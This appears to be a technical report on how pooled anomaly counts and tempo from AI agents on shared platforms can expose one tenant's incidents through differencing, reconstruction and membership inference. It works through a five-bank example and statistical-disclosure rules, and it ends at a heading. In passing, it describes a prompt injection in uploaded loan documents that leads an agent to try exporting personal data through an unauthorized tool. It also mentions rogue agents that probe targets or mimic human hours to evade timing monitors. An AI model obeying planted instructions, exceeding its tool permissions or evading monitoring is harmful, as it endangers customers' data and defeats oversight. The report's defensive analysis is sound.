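# What Aggregated Behavioral Metrics Reveal About Organizations on Shared AI Platforms

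## What tenants share and who sees it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal by taking a series of actions, such as looking up a record, calling a tool, writing to a database and checking the result. Many companies run their agents on platforms they share with other companies. Each company is a tenant, and the platform keeps its data separate from that of other tenants. Prompts, documents and logs stay with the tenant, but some platform operators, the companies that run the platforms, collect or plan to collect a few numbers about how the agents behave, such as how many actions they took, how many of those a detector flagged and how fast they worked. The operator combines these numbers so that each tenant can learn from problems at the others.

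This report covers what those numbers still reveal about a single tenant. A count of flagged actions contains no customer names or text, but it can jump in the week when someone attacks a bank's agents, and the bank may have good reasons to keep the attack private.

KYA (Know Your Agents) works this way. It is an open-source governance layer that wraps around a company's agents, scores how risky each one is and records what it does. In the design Quadri (2026) describes in *KYA*, raw prompts and model outputs stay inside the customer's own systems. Only summary counts go to a central collector, and signed policy recommendations come back. Quadri gives the example of a bank that has a sanctions-evasion incident. The collector receives the bank's counts, and the vendor uses them to recommend that other banks handle sanctions checks more strictly, without any loan applications or names passing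 between the banks.

Quadri acknowledges that KYA's upward channel uses neither differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much one party's data can change what comes out) nor secure aggregation (a protocol that shows the collector only the sum of the reports). When a customer runs few agents, Quadri writes, the counts "may leak coarse information about a customer's deployment". The bank in Quadri's running example has four agents, and only one screens names against the sanctions list, so even a few flags from that kind of tool point to that agent. Quadri recommends building a per-tenant privacy budget, a cap on total leakage over time, before companies in different industries pool sensitive counts.

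This is a designer's judgment about where the weak point is, and Quadri does not measure how much leaks. The collector is a reference implementation, which Quadri has not hardened into a service for many customers. Direct studies of leakage from agent platforms are scarce, so most of the evidence comes from neighboring settings such as location data, business statistics and federated learning (training a shared model from updates that each participant computes on its own data). A result from one of those settings applies to agent counts only if the counts share the feature that caused the leak.

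### Why companies pool the figures

If the counts leak, a company could refuse to send them. The main argument for sending them is that a company cannot tell from its own data whether a problem is widespread. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) considers agents that a vendor builds into a commercial product and delivers to hundreds of clients. Each client gets a filtered view of its own activity. Only the vendor sees patterns across clients, and it has no obligation to disclose them. A fault in the underlying agent can spread to the whole client base, so a bank that notices ten strange tool calls cannot tell whether it has a local glitch or the first signs of a fault affecting forty banks.

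Kale (2026) makes the same point about training in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Architecture for Multi-Tenant Agent Systems*, an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Kale argues that a tenant that learns only from its own traces keeps them private but misses anything that shows up only across tenants. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) add, in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, that some failures arise between the agents of different organizations, where no single organization's controls apply.

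Public incident reports cannot show how often agents fail. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogs publicly disclosed agent failures, and browser agents make up 434 of its cases, or 41.2%, compared with 17.6% for coding agents. These figures do not show that browser agents fail more often, because the counts depend on who publishes. A single research site supplies the largest block of cases, and hardly anyone reports a control that held. Most importantly, the number of times these agents ran without incident is unknown. A platform can compute a failure rate because it logs uneventful actions too.

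Industry has started to move toward sharing. On August 4, 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organizations, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes it as a draft for public comment on how organizations could confidentially learn from AI security incidents. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report cases in which an AI system gains unauthorized access to a third party's systems, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it lacks permission. The proposed deadlines include 72 hours for notifying customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

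SAFE would share incident reports, which are much more detailed than counts, but the debate around it shows what companies hope to gain from pooling information. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, quotes the security director Jacob Krell, who expects the most value from near misses because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news, yet other companies with similar agents need to know about it. A count of flagged actions includes these events, which a company would otherwise never have had to disclose.

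In *CyberAId*, Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026) describe an EU-funded security platform on which financial institutions would share detection rules, behavioral baselines and critical findings instead of raw data. A small asset manager would then gain some of a large bank's ability to spot attacks. Unlike Quadri, they include secure aggregation and differential privacy in the design. They have not yet validated the platform in their four planned use cases, and Quadri leaves tuning risk weights from pooled counts to future work. The argument that a tenant misses threats when it sees only its own data is strong, but there is still no evidence that pooled counts have prevented a repeat incident.

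### From a log to a rate

Each entry in an agent's log records which agent called which tool, when, and with what outcome. A detector then identifies the suspicious entries. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a commercial detector with three layers. Lightweight statistical models first pick out unusual sessions, a second layer assesses those sessions and explains its verdict, and a third examines individual tool calls. KYA relies more on fixed rules. It counts six kinds of misbehavior, including calls to tools outside an agent's approved list, attempts to reach another tenant's data, and output containing a forbidden class of data. By default, it totals them over 24 hours.

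The anomaly rate is the share of agent actions in a period that a detector flags as unusual or as breaking a rule. If tenant i's agents take nᵢ actions in a week and the detector flags fᵢ of them, then

rᵢ = fᵢ / nᵢ

A cohort is the set of tenants whose figures the operator combines into one published number. Its pooled rate is

R = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

The pooled rate is an average of the tenants' own rates, weighted by each tenant's number of actions, so busier tenants affect it more.

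The definition doesn't specify which unit to count. Quadri describes a loan agent that reads an application containing hidden instructions and tries to export applicants' personal data through a tool it has no right to use. That one attempt sets off three signals, so a platform that counts signals records three events, while one that counts flagged actions records one. Google Cloud's detector starts from whole sessions, a third possible unit. Rates from different platforms are comparable only if the platforms count the same thing. In this report, each flagged action counts as one flag, however many rules it broke.

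A high rate can also result from strict settings. KYA's customers can make its default risk weights stricter but not looser, and a bank with stricter weights will block more actions and so produce more flags from the same behavior. Someone who learns that a bank's rate is 2% needs to know that bank's normal rate before calling 2% an incident.

Tempo is how fast and in what rhythm agents act. The simplest measure is actions per hour:

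vᵢ = nᵢ / h

where h is the number of hours in the period, 168 for a week. Platforms also track tempo at a much finer grain. KYA compares the number of misbehavior signals per minute with the average over the past hour and raises an alert when the ratio passes a set factor. A group of agents that produced 12 signals in the past hour has a baseline of 0.2 a minute, so three signals in the next minute would be 15 times the baseline.

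The case for pooling timing data is weaker than the case for pooling anomaly rates. Bollinger and colleagues list timing among the behavioral signs of an AI system that has escaped control, but all three experts they consulted about it doubted its reliability, largely because a capable system could mimic human working hours. Timing data does help detect simpler faults, such as an agent stuck in a loop and wasting computing time. When deciding whether to collect it, an operator should weigh that modest benefit against what the timing of agents' activity reveals about the company using them.

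### Five banks in one week

This report uses one example throughout. Five banks, A to E, use the same agent platform and form one cohort. The operator publishes one weekly total for the whole cohort. (KYA sends back recommendations, not statistics, so the example includes a published total only to keep the arithmetic visible.) In the example week, someone plants hidden instructions in documents that loan applicants upload to bank B. B's agents repeatedly try to use tools they have no permission to use, and the detector flags them.

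| Bank | Actions | Flags | Anomaly rate | Actions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200,000 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 1,190 |
| B | 300,000 | 6,000 | 2.0% | 1,786 |
| C | 100,000 | 400 | 0.4% | 595 |
| D | 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 595 |
| E | 100,000 | 300 | 0.3% | 595 |
| Published total | 800,000 | 8,200 | 1.025% | 4,762 |

The secret is B's incident, and only the last row leaves the platform operator. This report calls any output that leaves the operator a release, whether it is a statistic, a trained model, an alert threshold or a policy recommendation.

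The incident clearly shows in the total. The other four banks together had 2,200 flags in 500,000 actions, a rate of 0.44%. At that rate, B would have had 1,320 flags instead of 6,000, and the published rate would also have been 0.44% instead of 1.025%. B's privacy depends entirely on the fact that the total doesn't identify which bank had the incident.

### Secrets about people and secrets about companies

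Aggregation protects individuals much better than it protects companies. Quadri estimates that one loan application leaves 20 to 30 entries in the log. Even if every entry counted as an action, a single applicant would make up less than 0.004% of the cohort's 800,000 actions, and nobody could find that applicant in the total. Bank B, however, accounts for 37.5% of the actions and 73% of the flags. Removing names from the data doesn't make the bank's share any less visible, because the counts never included names.

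A tenant may want to hide more than incidents. If a bank is quietly testing an agent-run mortgage service, its action count will climb weeks before it announces the product. Kale lists human approvals and rejections among the data that agent systems produce, and hourly counts of these would give some indication of how many people are on shift to review requests. Metrics can also expose weak controls. KYA counts attempts to plant instructions separately from attempts that succeed, and an attacker could infer from a high ratio of successes to attempts that the bank's defenses are weak. Some tenants want to hide that they are customers at all, since an attacker who knows this also knows which platform's flaws to study.

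"Private" therefore means little until it is clear whose privacy is being protected. Kale requires an operator to name the protected entity, such as a single event, a user or a whole tenant, before training starts. Even if no user's data can noticeably change the result, the result may still reveal that bank B had a bad week.

### Three observers

How much of the table an observer can reconstruct depends on where the observer stands.

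The platform operator sees the most. Without secure aggregation, each bank's row reaches the collector before it is added to the others, so the operator can read that B had 6,000 flags. In Quadri's threat model, the collector is assumed to be trustworthy. That may be reasonable for the vendor as a company, but a curious employee or an intruder could also read the rows, and a court could order their disclosure. Kale wants the aggregating service not to see individual contributions in normal operation. Kale also warns that combining the coordinator and aggregator in one service, though simpler to run, changes whom the tenants have to trust.

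A fellow tenant sees the release and its own row. Bank A knows that 1,000 of the 8,200 flags and 200,000 of the 800,000 actions are its own, so, unlike the public, it can subtract them and see that the other tenants account for 7,200 flags and 600,000 actions. It may well know which other banks are in the cohort, especially in an exchange organized by industry, and it has a motive to look because it competes with them. Small cohorts increase the exposure, which is one reason Kale would have the operator reject or delay them.

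An outsider, such as a journalist, an investor or an attacker, sees the release only if the operator publishes it or a tenant passes it on. A figure sent to every tenant should be treated as public, since any tenant can forward it. Outsiders have no data of their own to subtract from the figure, but they can compare it with press releases, job advertisements and outage notices. Some outsiders may also gain closer access. Axios reports that the SAFE draft would invite government agencies in as "non-controlling observers", and on a platform that accepts any paying customer, an outsider can become a tenant by opening an account.

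## Working out one tenant's figures from a published total

The last row of the five-bank table shows 8,200 flags in 800,000 actions, without identifying any bank. A reader can recover bank B's 6,000 flags from that row mostly by differencing, which means subtracting known or earlier figures from a total to isolate one contributor. Statistical offices have dealt with differencing for decades, because a national table of company turnover has the same structure as a platform's table of flags. Each published number is a sum of private numbers from a few firms, and those firms are among the readers.

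### Subtracting known figures

After bank A subtracts its own 1,000 flags from the total, 7,200 remain for the other four banks. That is the upper limit on B's flags, and it is 20% above the true figure of 6,000. For actions, the same subtraction gives a limit of 600,000, twice B's true figure of 300,000. The limit is close to a bank's true figure only when that bank accounts for nearly everything that remains, as happens with flags when one bank has an incident.

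A still has to work out which bank it is looking at, since the limit of 7,200 applies to both B and C. It may know that B is the largest of the four, or B may have posted a notice that its loan portal was down. SDCTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a handbook chapter on protecting tables of business statistics, assumes that competitors and others who already know the industry will read them. In one example, a region has 51 mining companies, one of which accounts for 99% of the turnover. A rival in the next region knows which company is the big one, even if it may not be able to name all 51, and can treat the regional total as that company's turnover.

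If tenants collude, they can subtract more:

| Who pools figures | Flags left over | Overestimate of B's 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (an outsider) | 8,200 | 37% |
| A | 7,200 | 20% |
| A and C | 6,800 | 13% |
| A, C and D | 6,300 | 5% |
| A, C, D and E | 6,000 | 0% |

SDCTools considers a coalition of competitors rather theoretical and thinks a financial adviser who works for several of them is more likely. On an agent platform, the equivalent would be a security consultant or contractor who sets up agents for several banks and sees each client's figures in the normal course of work. Kale describes a more deliberate version, in which whoever selects the cohort fills it with the attacker's partners, so that the target's contribution is the only unknown. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, because the attacker needs only the sum. (An attacker can also create the partners by opening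 accounts.)

An outsider with no figures of its own to subtract can compare two releases instead. Suppose B leaves the platform after the incident and the other four banks' figures stay the same. The new total is 2,200 flags in 500,000 actions, down by 6,000 flags and 300,000 actions. Those differences are B's figures, and anyone who kept both releases and knows that B left can compute them.

The estimate is off by however much the other banks' combined figure changes. If their flags rise by 10%, to 2,420, the published total drops by 5,780, which is within 4% of B's true figure. If B had left after a quiet week with 1,320 flags, the same rise of 220 would have put the estimate off by 17%. A bad week is a plausible reason for leaving, and a tenant that leaves right after one is the easiest to measure.

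The totals can also reveal something about B while it stays in the cohort. In a quiet week, at the other banks' rate, the cohort would have had 3,520 flags. The total jumped to 8,200, so an outsider can estimate that the incident added about 4,680. Corrections can also expose B's figures. If B reports 500 flags late and the operator reissues the total, the difference between the two versions is B's late report.

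### Overlapping breakdowns

A tenant that wants to compare itself with similar companies will ask for totals by region or line of business. Suppose A, B and C are in the east and D and E in the west, while B, D and E lend to consumers and A and C lend to businesses. The operator decides to publish no figure with fewer than three contributors, so it withholds the western and business-lending groups. Three figures remain:

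A + B + C + D + E = 8,200 (all banks)

A + B + C = 7,400 (eastern banks)

B + D + E = 6,800 (consumer lenders)

Adding the second and third equations counts every bank once and B twice. Subtracting the first leaves B:

7,400 + 6,800 − 8,200 = 6,000

This answer is exact, and the attacker only needs to know which bank belongs to which group, which is usually public. It doesn't need inside figures, collusion or a second week of data. Other banks are exposed too. Subtracting the consumer lenders' figure from the total gives 1,400 for A and C together, so A can subtract its own 1,000 and learn that C had 400. D can learn E's figure in the same way.

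Each published total is an equation whose unknowns are the tenants' figures. An attacker can recover one tenant's figure if multiplying the equations by suitable numbers and adding them cancels every other tenant's figure. In the example, the multipliers are 1, 1 and −1. This can work even when the other figures can't all be recovered. In the example, an outsider can find B's figure but still can't separate A's from C's.

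Counting equations can therefore mislead. Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2025), in *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW*, give an example with the wages of five small businesses, broken down by county and by sector. Two county totals and two sector totals give four equations for the wages of four of the businesses. The county totals add up to the same amount as the sector totals, so one equation repeats information in the other three and the four wages stay undetermined, although the paper describes them as uniquely solvable. Subtracting the other counties' totals from the grand total does reveal the wages of the fifth business, the only one in its county and its sector.

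Breaking totals down by agent type spreads a bank's flags over several cells if it runs several types. This adds unknowns, which helps protect the bank's figures, but each cell also has fewer contributors, which makes those figures easier to work out. If few banks in the cohort run a sanctions-screening agent like the one in Quadri's example, the total for that type is close to a single bank's total.

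### When a rate hides the counts

An operator could publish only the pooled anomaly rate, 1.025%, without the flag and action counts. Tenant A would then have no totals to subtract its own 1,000 flags and 200,000 actions from. It couldn't work out the totals from the rate either, because 1.025% fits a cohort of 400,000 actions as well as one of 4 million. SDCTools says that tables of ratios typically need no protection of this kind, because the ratios don't sum to a total. It makes an exception where readers can estimate the denominators quite closely, both for the whole cell and for individual companies.

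On an agent platform, that exception may well be the normal case. If A can guess the cohort's 800,000 actions to within 10%, its estimate of the other banks' flags falls between 6,380 and 8,020. The true figure is 7,200. A could base its guess on the operator's marketing, an earlier release or the size of the banks. Companies often publish rough measures of their own size, such as Microsoft's public figure of about 125,000 employees, which Webb and colleagues point to. The operator may even supply the denominator. The table's last row includes a pooled tempo of 4,762 actions per hour, and multiplying that by the 168 hours in a week gives almost exactly 800,000, so an operator that withholds counts has to withhold tempo as well.

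When a tenant leaves, the attacker needs even less. Let w be B's share of the cohort's actions, R₁ the pooled rate with B and R₂ the rate without it. If the other banks hold steady, B's own rate is

r_B = (R₁ − (1 − w) × R₂) / w

With R₁ = 1.025%, R₂ = 0.44% and w = 37.5%, the formula gives 2.0%, which is correct. It doesn't use the total number of actions. Analysts routinely estimate market share, so an attacker could estimate B's. An estimate of 30% gives 2.4%, and an estimate of 45% gives 1.7%. Either result is close enough to conclude that B's flag rate was about four or five times normal.

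If the operator published a simple average instead of a weighted one, the denominator would be the number of banks, which every member probably knows. The simple average of the five banks' rates is 0.74%, so the rates add up to 5 × 0.74% = 3.7%. The banks can subtract their own rates from that sum, just as they subtract flags from a total.

Rounding protects a tenant's figures a little. A published rate of 1.0% could mean anything from 0.95% to 1.05%, or 7,600 to 8,400 flags in 800,000 actions. That uncertainty of about 400 flags either way might hide a small bank's flags from an ordinary week, but not an incident that produced 6,000 flags.

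### Many fairly accurate answers

Rounding raises the more general question of how much error an operator would need if it published many figures. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim answered this in 2003, in work that led to the definition of differential privacy. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes the lesson the field has since drawn: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

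Suppose a platform has n tenants, and each has one secret bit, which is 1 if it had an incident this week and 0 if it did not. The operator answers questions of the form "how many tenants in this group had an incident?", and every answer is off by at most E. If the operator answers for every possible group, an attacker with unlimited computing time can recover all but at most 4E of the n bits.

In the proof, the attacker searches for any list of n bits that fits all the answers to within E. At least one exists, because the true list fits. For the group of tenants that the attacker's list wrongly marks as having had an incident, the true count is 0 and the list's count is the size of the group. The published answer for that group is within E of both counts, so the group has at most 2E members. By the same reasoning, the list wrongly marks at most 2E tenants as having had no incident, so it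 contains at most 4E mistakes in all. With 100 tenants and answers accurate to within 2, the attacker gets at least 92 right.

No platform will answer for every possible group drawn from 100 tenants, but Dinur and Nissim also found an efficient version of the attack. It recovers nearly all the bits from on the order of n(log n)² randomly chosen groups, provided the errors in the answers are well below the square root of n. The attacker can do the calculation with linear programming, a standard method for solving large sets of equations and inequalities. The limit depends on the square root because the mistakes in a wrong list partly cancel by chance. If a list is wrong about 20 of the 100 tenants, with ten mistakes in each direction, its count for a random group is typically off by only about two. Errors in the answers much larger than that would hide the mistakes. If the errors are much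 smaller, each new group gives the attacker another chance to rule the list out, and after enough groups only lists close to the truth remain.

The attack also works in practice. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) describes its use against Diffix, a system that adds a small amount of noise to its answers to analysts' database queries. The original attack required a complete list of client identifiers, whereas a follow-up simulation inferred which identifiers were present. A personal laptop solved every linear program in the simulations in under four seconds. More noise and fewer queries made the reconstruction less accurate, while database size seemed to have little effect.

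Whether this applies to agent metrics depends on how the operator publishes them. Diffix let analysts choose their questions. A dashboard where tenants can filter by region, size, industry and agent type gives them similar freedom, and a determined user could collect hundreds of overlapping totals in an afternoon. A single weekly total, by contrast, is not enough to work out 100 separate figures. Fixed sets of tables fall between these two cases. *DeSIA* (2025) describes attacks on such tables, in which a program searches for a dataset whose statistics match the published ones as closely as possible. Regional and industry groups are not random, so they may hide some tenants well and expose others completely, as they exposed B.

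The figure an attacker wants also has to stay the same from one published total to the next. Flags change weekly, so ten weekly totals cover ten different sets of numbers. But a bank's usual anomaly rate changes slowly, so an attacker can estimate it by combining many weeks of totals.

### How statistical offices decide what to publish

Statistical offices screen each total before they release it. Their simplest rule is a minimum number of contributors, and SDCTools gives three as the usual choice. With one contributor, the total is that company's figure. With two, each can subtract its own figure to get the other's. With three or more, nobody can work out another company's exact figure without a partner or outside information. An office worried that three contributors might pool their figures would raise the minimum to five, which the five-bank cohort just meets.

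A minimum count ignores how much each company contributes, so offices add dominance rules. Under an (n, k) rule, a total is unsafe if the n largest contributors supply more than k% of it. B alone supplies 73% of the flags, so the total would fail a one-company limit of 60% and pass one of 80%. A total that passes a one-company limit can still let the second-largest company closely estimate the largest company's figure. In an example from SDCTools, the two largest companies contribute 50,000 and 49,000 to a total of 100,000. The total passes a 90% limit, but the second company can subtract its own figure and get 51,000 for its rival, which is only 2% too high.

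The p% rule is aimed directly at that subtraction. Let X be the total and x₁ and x₂ the two largest contributions. Apart from x₁'s owner, the company best placed to estimate x₁ is the second largest, because it can subtract the most. Its estimate is X − x₂, which is too high by X − x₁ − x₂. The office publishes only if this error is at least p% of the largest contribution:

X − x₁ − x₂ ≥ (p / 100) × x₁

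For the incident week, the remainder is 8,200 − 6,000 − 1,000 = 1,200. The operator may publish the total at p = 15, which requires a remainder of at least 900, but must withhold it at p = 25, which requires at least 1,500. The cutoff is p = 20 because A overestimated B by 20%. SDCTools prefers this rule to a dominance limit on the two largest companies, which tends to block totals that are safe enough to publish.

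The same five banks can be safe for one metric and unsafe for another:

| Published figure | Total | Largest (B) | Second (A) | Remainder | Remainder as share of B's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags, incident week | 8,200 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 20% |
| Flags, quiet week | 3,520 | 1,320 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 91% |
| Actions | 800,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | 100% |

An operator has to run the test on every metric in every period, because it would miss the problem if it approved the cohort only once, based on company size or a quiet week.

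Applying the rule also requires knowing which tenants share an owner. Companies often report through several branches, and SDCTools recommends merging these before applying the rule. If A and C belonged to the same banking group, that group could subtract 1,400 flags from the total. The remainder would fall to 800, or 13% of B's figure, and the total would fail the rule even at p = 15.

SDCTools insists that an office keep p secret, because a contributor who knows p can estimate another's figure more closely. In the example, A knows that B's flags and the remainder add up to 7,200. If A also knows that the operator uses p = 15, it can infer from the publication of the total that the remainder is at least 15% of B's figure. B can therefore have had at most 7,200 / 1.15, or about 6,261 flags, and A's overestimate falls from 20% to 4%. But a platform operator that relied on the p% rule would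 have to ask tenants to trust a setting they can't see, whereas Kale would let every tenant inspect a task's settings, including the minimum cohort size, before contributing anything.

Withholding an unsafe figure is not enough if readers can recover it from the others. In SDCTools' example, a sector produces 56,600 million euros, and two of its three subsectors produce 47,600 and 8,002. The statistical office withholds the third figure, but anyone can find it by subtraction: 998. Offices therefore also withhold some figures that would be safe on their own, which is called complementary or secondary suppression.

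With a minimum of three contributors per total, the operator cannot publish any breakdown of a five-bank cohort alongside its grand total. Splitting five banks into two groups leaves at most two in one of them, and readers can find that group's total by subtracting the other group's total from the grand total. A cohort needs at least six members before the operator can publish a two-way split alongside the grand total.

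According to Webb and colleagues, the Bureau of Labor Statistics withholds over 60% of the more than 3.6 million figures in the US Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, which covers more than 10 million workplaces. In their five-business example, protecting one company means withholding four of seven figures, including the grand total. Readers can still use the published figures to compute the lowest and highest possible value of each withheld figure, since no company has negative wages or a negative number of flags. The office therefore has to check that this range is wide enough.

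### Antitrust limits on exchanging data

Competition authorities reached similar rules for a different reason. They worry that competitors who can see each other's prices, wages or output will stop competing on them. In 1996 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issued health care policy statements that described a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and wages. The agencies would normally not challenge a survey if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed to each statistic, no provider accounted for more than 25% of it, and recipients could not identify any one provider's figures. Companies in other industries came to use these thresholds as a guide.

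The five-bank release would fall outside the zone. It has five contributors, but B supplies 37.5% of the actions and 73% of the flags, and the data are only a few days old. The 25% limit is far stricter than the p% tests above. If nobody supplies more than a quarter of a total, the two largest contributors together supply at most half, so the remainder is at least twice the largest contribution. The second-largest company's estimate of its biggest rival would therefore be at least 200% too high. The three-month delay would also protect tenants, but it would defeat the purpose of pooling, which is to warn other banks during an attack.

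The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed that July. Doha Mekki, then a senior official in the department's antitrust division, argued that machine learning and pricing algorithms had undermined the assumption that old, aggregated data are harmless. According to the American Action Forum, a policy institute, the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that those guidelines also contained safety zones.

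No new numbers have replaced them. In February 2026 the two agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance, and the FTC's notice lists information and data sharing among the business practices that might need it. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies as still revisiting and updating the guidelines. In its comments to the inquiry, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) asked the agencies to restore a safe harbor for collaborators with a combined market share of up to 20%. That would give companies some certainty, but a limit on market share would not stop a member from subtracting its own figures from the published total.

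In the meantime, what the companies share probably matters more than how many contribute. The law firm Pillsbury points out that the agencies have treated properly structured exchanges of technical cyber threat information as low-risk. Counts of blocked attacks are similar to that kind of information. Tempo and action counts are harder to defend because, for a bank whose agents process loans, they come close to measuring output. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that a Justice Department official, Daniel Glad, has told companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go. That advice would also apply to a platform's tenants if its pooled figures ever reached an agent that sets loan rates.

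### Repeated releases and outside knowledge

The main weakness of all these rules on a platform that publishes every week is that they test one release at a time. The totals from before and after B left both pass the p% rule at p = 15, and both have at least four contributors. In the second total, A has 1,000 flags, D has 500, and the remaining 700 are 70% of A's figure. An operator that checked the totals separately would publish both, and a reader could then subtract one from the other to get B's figure.

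A larger cohort does little to hide the figures of a tenant that leaves. Kale's sample configuration, which is only an illustration, sets a minimum of 25 participants. That makes it much harder to assemble enough partners to subtract everyone else's figures, but when one tenant leaves a cohort of 25, the resulting drop in the total still reflects that tenant's figures. The only extra protection is the random variation in the other 24 tenants' figures. If each bank's weekly flags vary independently by about 100, the sum for four banks varies by about 200 and the sum for 24 by about 490, both small compared with 6,000.

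An operator could treat the difference between two releases as a figure and apply the minimum to that too. It would then keep the cohort fixed for, say, a quarter and let tenants join or leave only in groups of three or more. Kale recommends against releasing figures for each training round that would allow differencing across small cohorts, and leaves open whether to prohibit it below a certain cohort size. A prohibition seems the better default because the subtraction takes so little skill, although readers could still notice a jump within a fixed cohort.

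Suppression itself leaks information when the figures change from week to week. With p = 25, the operator would publish the flag total in every quiet week and withhold it in the week of B's incident. Everyone would see the gap and could infer that one bank had suddenly come to dominate the total. Statistical offices have this problem to a lesser degree, because a company that dominates its region's turnover usually did so the year before as well. An operator could avoid the signal by deciding in advance which figures to publish, but it would then have to choose cohorts that would still pass the suppression test during an incident. This cohort of five banks would fail because one bank's flags can rise from 1,320 to 6,000 in a week.

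The rules also depend on guesses about what readers already know. The basic p% rule assumes that A knows nothing about the three smaller banks except that their counts aren't negative. But A could assume that C, D and E have about the same flag rate as its own, 0.5%. That rate would give them 1,500 flags on their 300,000 actions, and subtracting those from 7,200 leaves 5,700 for B. This estimate is 5% too low, whereas the original was 20% too high. A refinement called the (p, q) rule allows for this by assuming that A can estimate the remainder to within q%. The total is then unsafe if the remainder is less than p/q times the largest contribution. With p = 15 and q = 25, the remainder would have to be at least 3,600. C, D and E have only 1,200 flags, so the total fails this rule even though it passed the basic one at p = 15.

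Nobody can set q with much confidence. SDCTools gives the example of a total with 100 contributors, 99 of which are listed companies that publish the same figures in their accounts. Anyone can subtract those figures from the total to find the hundredth company's, so in principle the office would need a minimum of 101 contributors. It can't apply that standard everywhere, and it usually can't tell which totals are affected. Banks that publish security statistics, or report incidents to an exchange such as SAFE, would expose the remaining members of their cohort in the same way.

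This problem is worse when several publishers can release figures from the same data. The US wage census has 54 data owners, including every state, and each can release statistics about its own part. Webb and colleagues warn that extra figures from Pennsylvania could let an attacker work out withheld figures for businesses in New York. They add that suppression protects only against attackers who add, subtract and multiply, and offers no assurance against statistical methods that estimate the missing values. The bureau holds back new tables because it can't predict which withheld figures in old tables they would reveal. An operator adding a chart to its dashboard would have to check the chart against every total that the operator, its tenants and any industry exchange have already published, or add noise to the figures.

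## Testing whether a tenant is in the data

Subtracting figures from a total works only if the attacker knows which tenants the total covers. If the operator keeps that list private, the attacker has a reason to find out who is on it. Membership inference means working out from a release whether a given person, record or tenant contributed to it. The attacker already knows some of the target's figures and wants to learn whether those figures went into the published average.

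What membership reveals about a tenant depends on how the operator chose the cohort. If the cohort is every tenant on the platform, membership shows only that a company is a customer. But if the operator also publishes averages for tenants that suffered a successful attack last quarter, to show others what one looks like, anyone who can place bank B in that cohort learns that an attack on B succeeded. *Knock Knock, Who's There?* (Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro, 2017) gives a medical example in which finding a person in a dataset on the movements of Alzheimer's patients reveals that person's diagnosis.

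### The membership game

Pyrgelis and colleagues define the attack as a game between an attacker and a challenger who holds the data. The attacker names a target. The challenger picks a random group of other people and tosses a coin, then adds the target to the group on heads or another random person on tails, so the group is the same size either way. The attacker sees the group's totals and guesses how the coin fell. Random guessing wins half the time, so any leak would raise the success rate above one half over many rounds.

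The game leaves out some things an attacker might learn about the target. If the pooled figures show that banks whose agents read uploaded documents suffer more attacks, and B is such a bank, readers may suspect that B has been attacked. They would suspect it just as much if B had never contributed any figures, so B couldn't prevent the inference by leaving the platform. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, does not count this as a privacy attack, because finding such patterns is the purpose of the analysis.

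### The test

In the incident week, the five banks' published anomaly rate was 1.025%. Suppose an outsider knows that the usual rate for banks is about 0.44% and has heard from a contractor that B's rate that week was 2.0%. Both B and the cohort were above normal, which is slight evidence that B is in the cohort. Any other bank with a bad week would explain the cohort's high rate equally well, so the outsider needs many such comparisons.

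Suppose the operator publishes averages of d metrics over n tenants, all with equal weight. For metric j, let μⱼ and σⱼ be the mean and standard deviation among similar companies in general, yⱼ the target's value and aⱼ the published average. The attacker measures how far each is from the mean:

zⱼ = (yⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

gⱼ = (aⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

The score is the sum of the products:

S = z₁g₁ + z₂g₂ + … + z_d g_d

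If the target is not in the cohort, its deviations are independent of the cohort's, so the products average out to 0 and the expected score is 0. Averaging over n tenants reduces the variance of gⱼ to 1/n, so each product also has a variance of 1/n. If the d metrics are independent, the score has a standard deviation of √(d/n).

If the target is in the cohort, one nth of gⱼ is the target's own deviation. Each product then contains zⱼ²/n, which averages 1/n, and the expected score is d/n. The spread hardly changes. Dividing the difference in expected scores by the standard deviation gives the gap between "in" and "out":

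(d/n) / √(d/n) = √(d/n)

Visscher and Hill (2009), in *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, derived the same gap for genetic data by a different method, comparing how probable the data are under each hypothesis. In a simulation with 50,000 genetic markers, a sample of 10,000 people and a 5% false alarm rate, their test detected 71% of members, compared with the 72% predicted by the formula.

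A platform that publishes 20 metrics a week for a year releases 1,040 values. With 50 tenants, the gap is √(1,040/50), or about 4.6 standard deviations, which leaves little doubt about whether a tenant is in the data. With five tenants, a single week of 20 metrics gives a gap of 2 standard deviations.

Large tenants are easier to detect because pooled rates, like those in the five-bank example, weight each tenant by its number of actions. If a tenant in the cohort of 50 supplies 10% of the actions instead of an equal share of 2%, its gap is about five times as large.

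### Correlated weeks and imperfect averages

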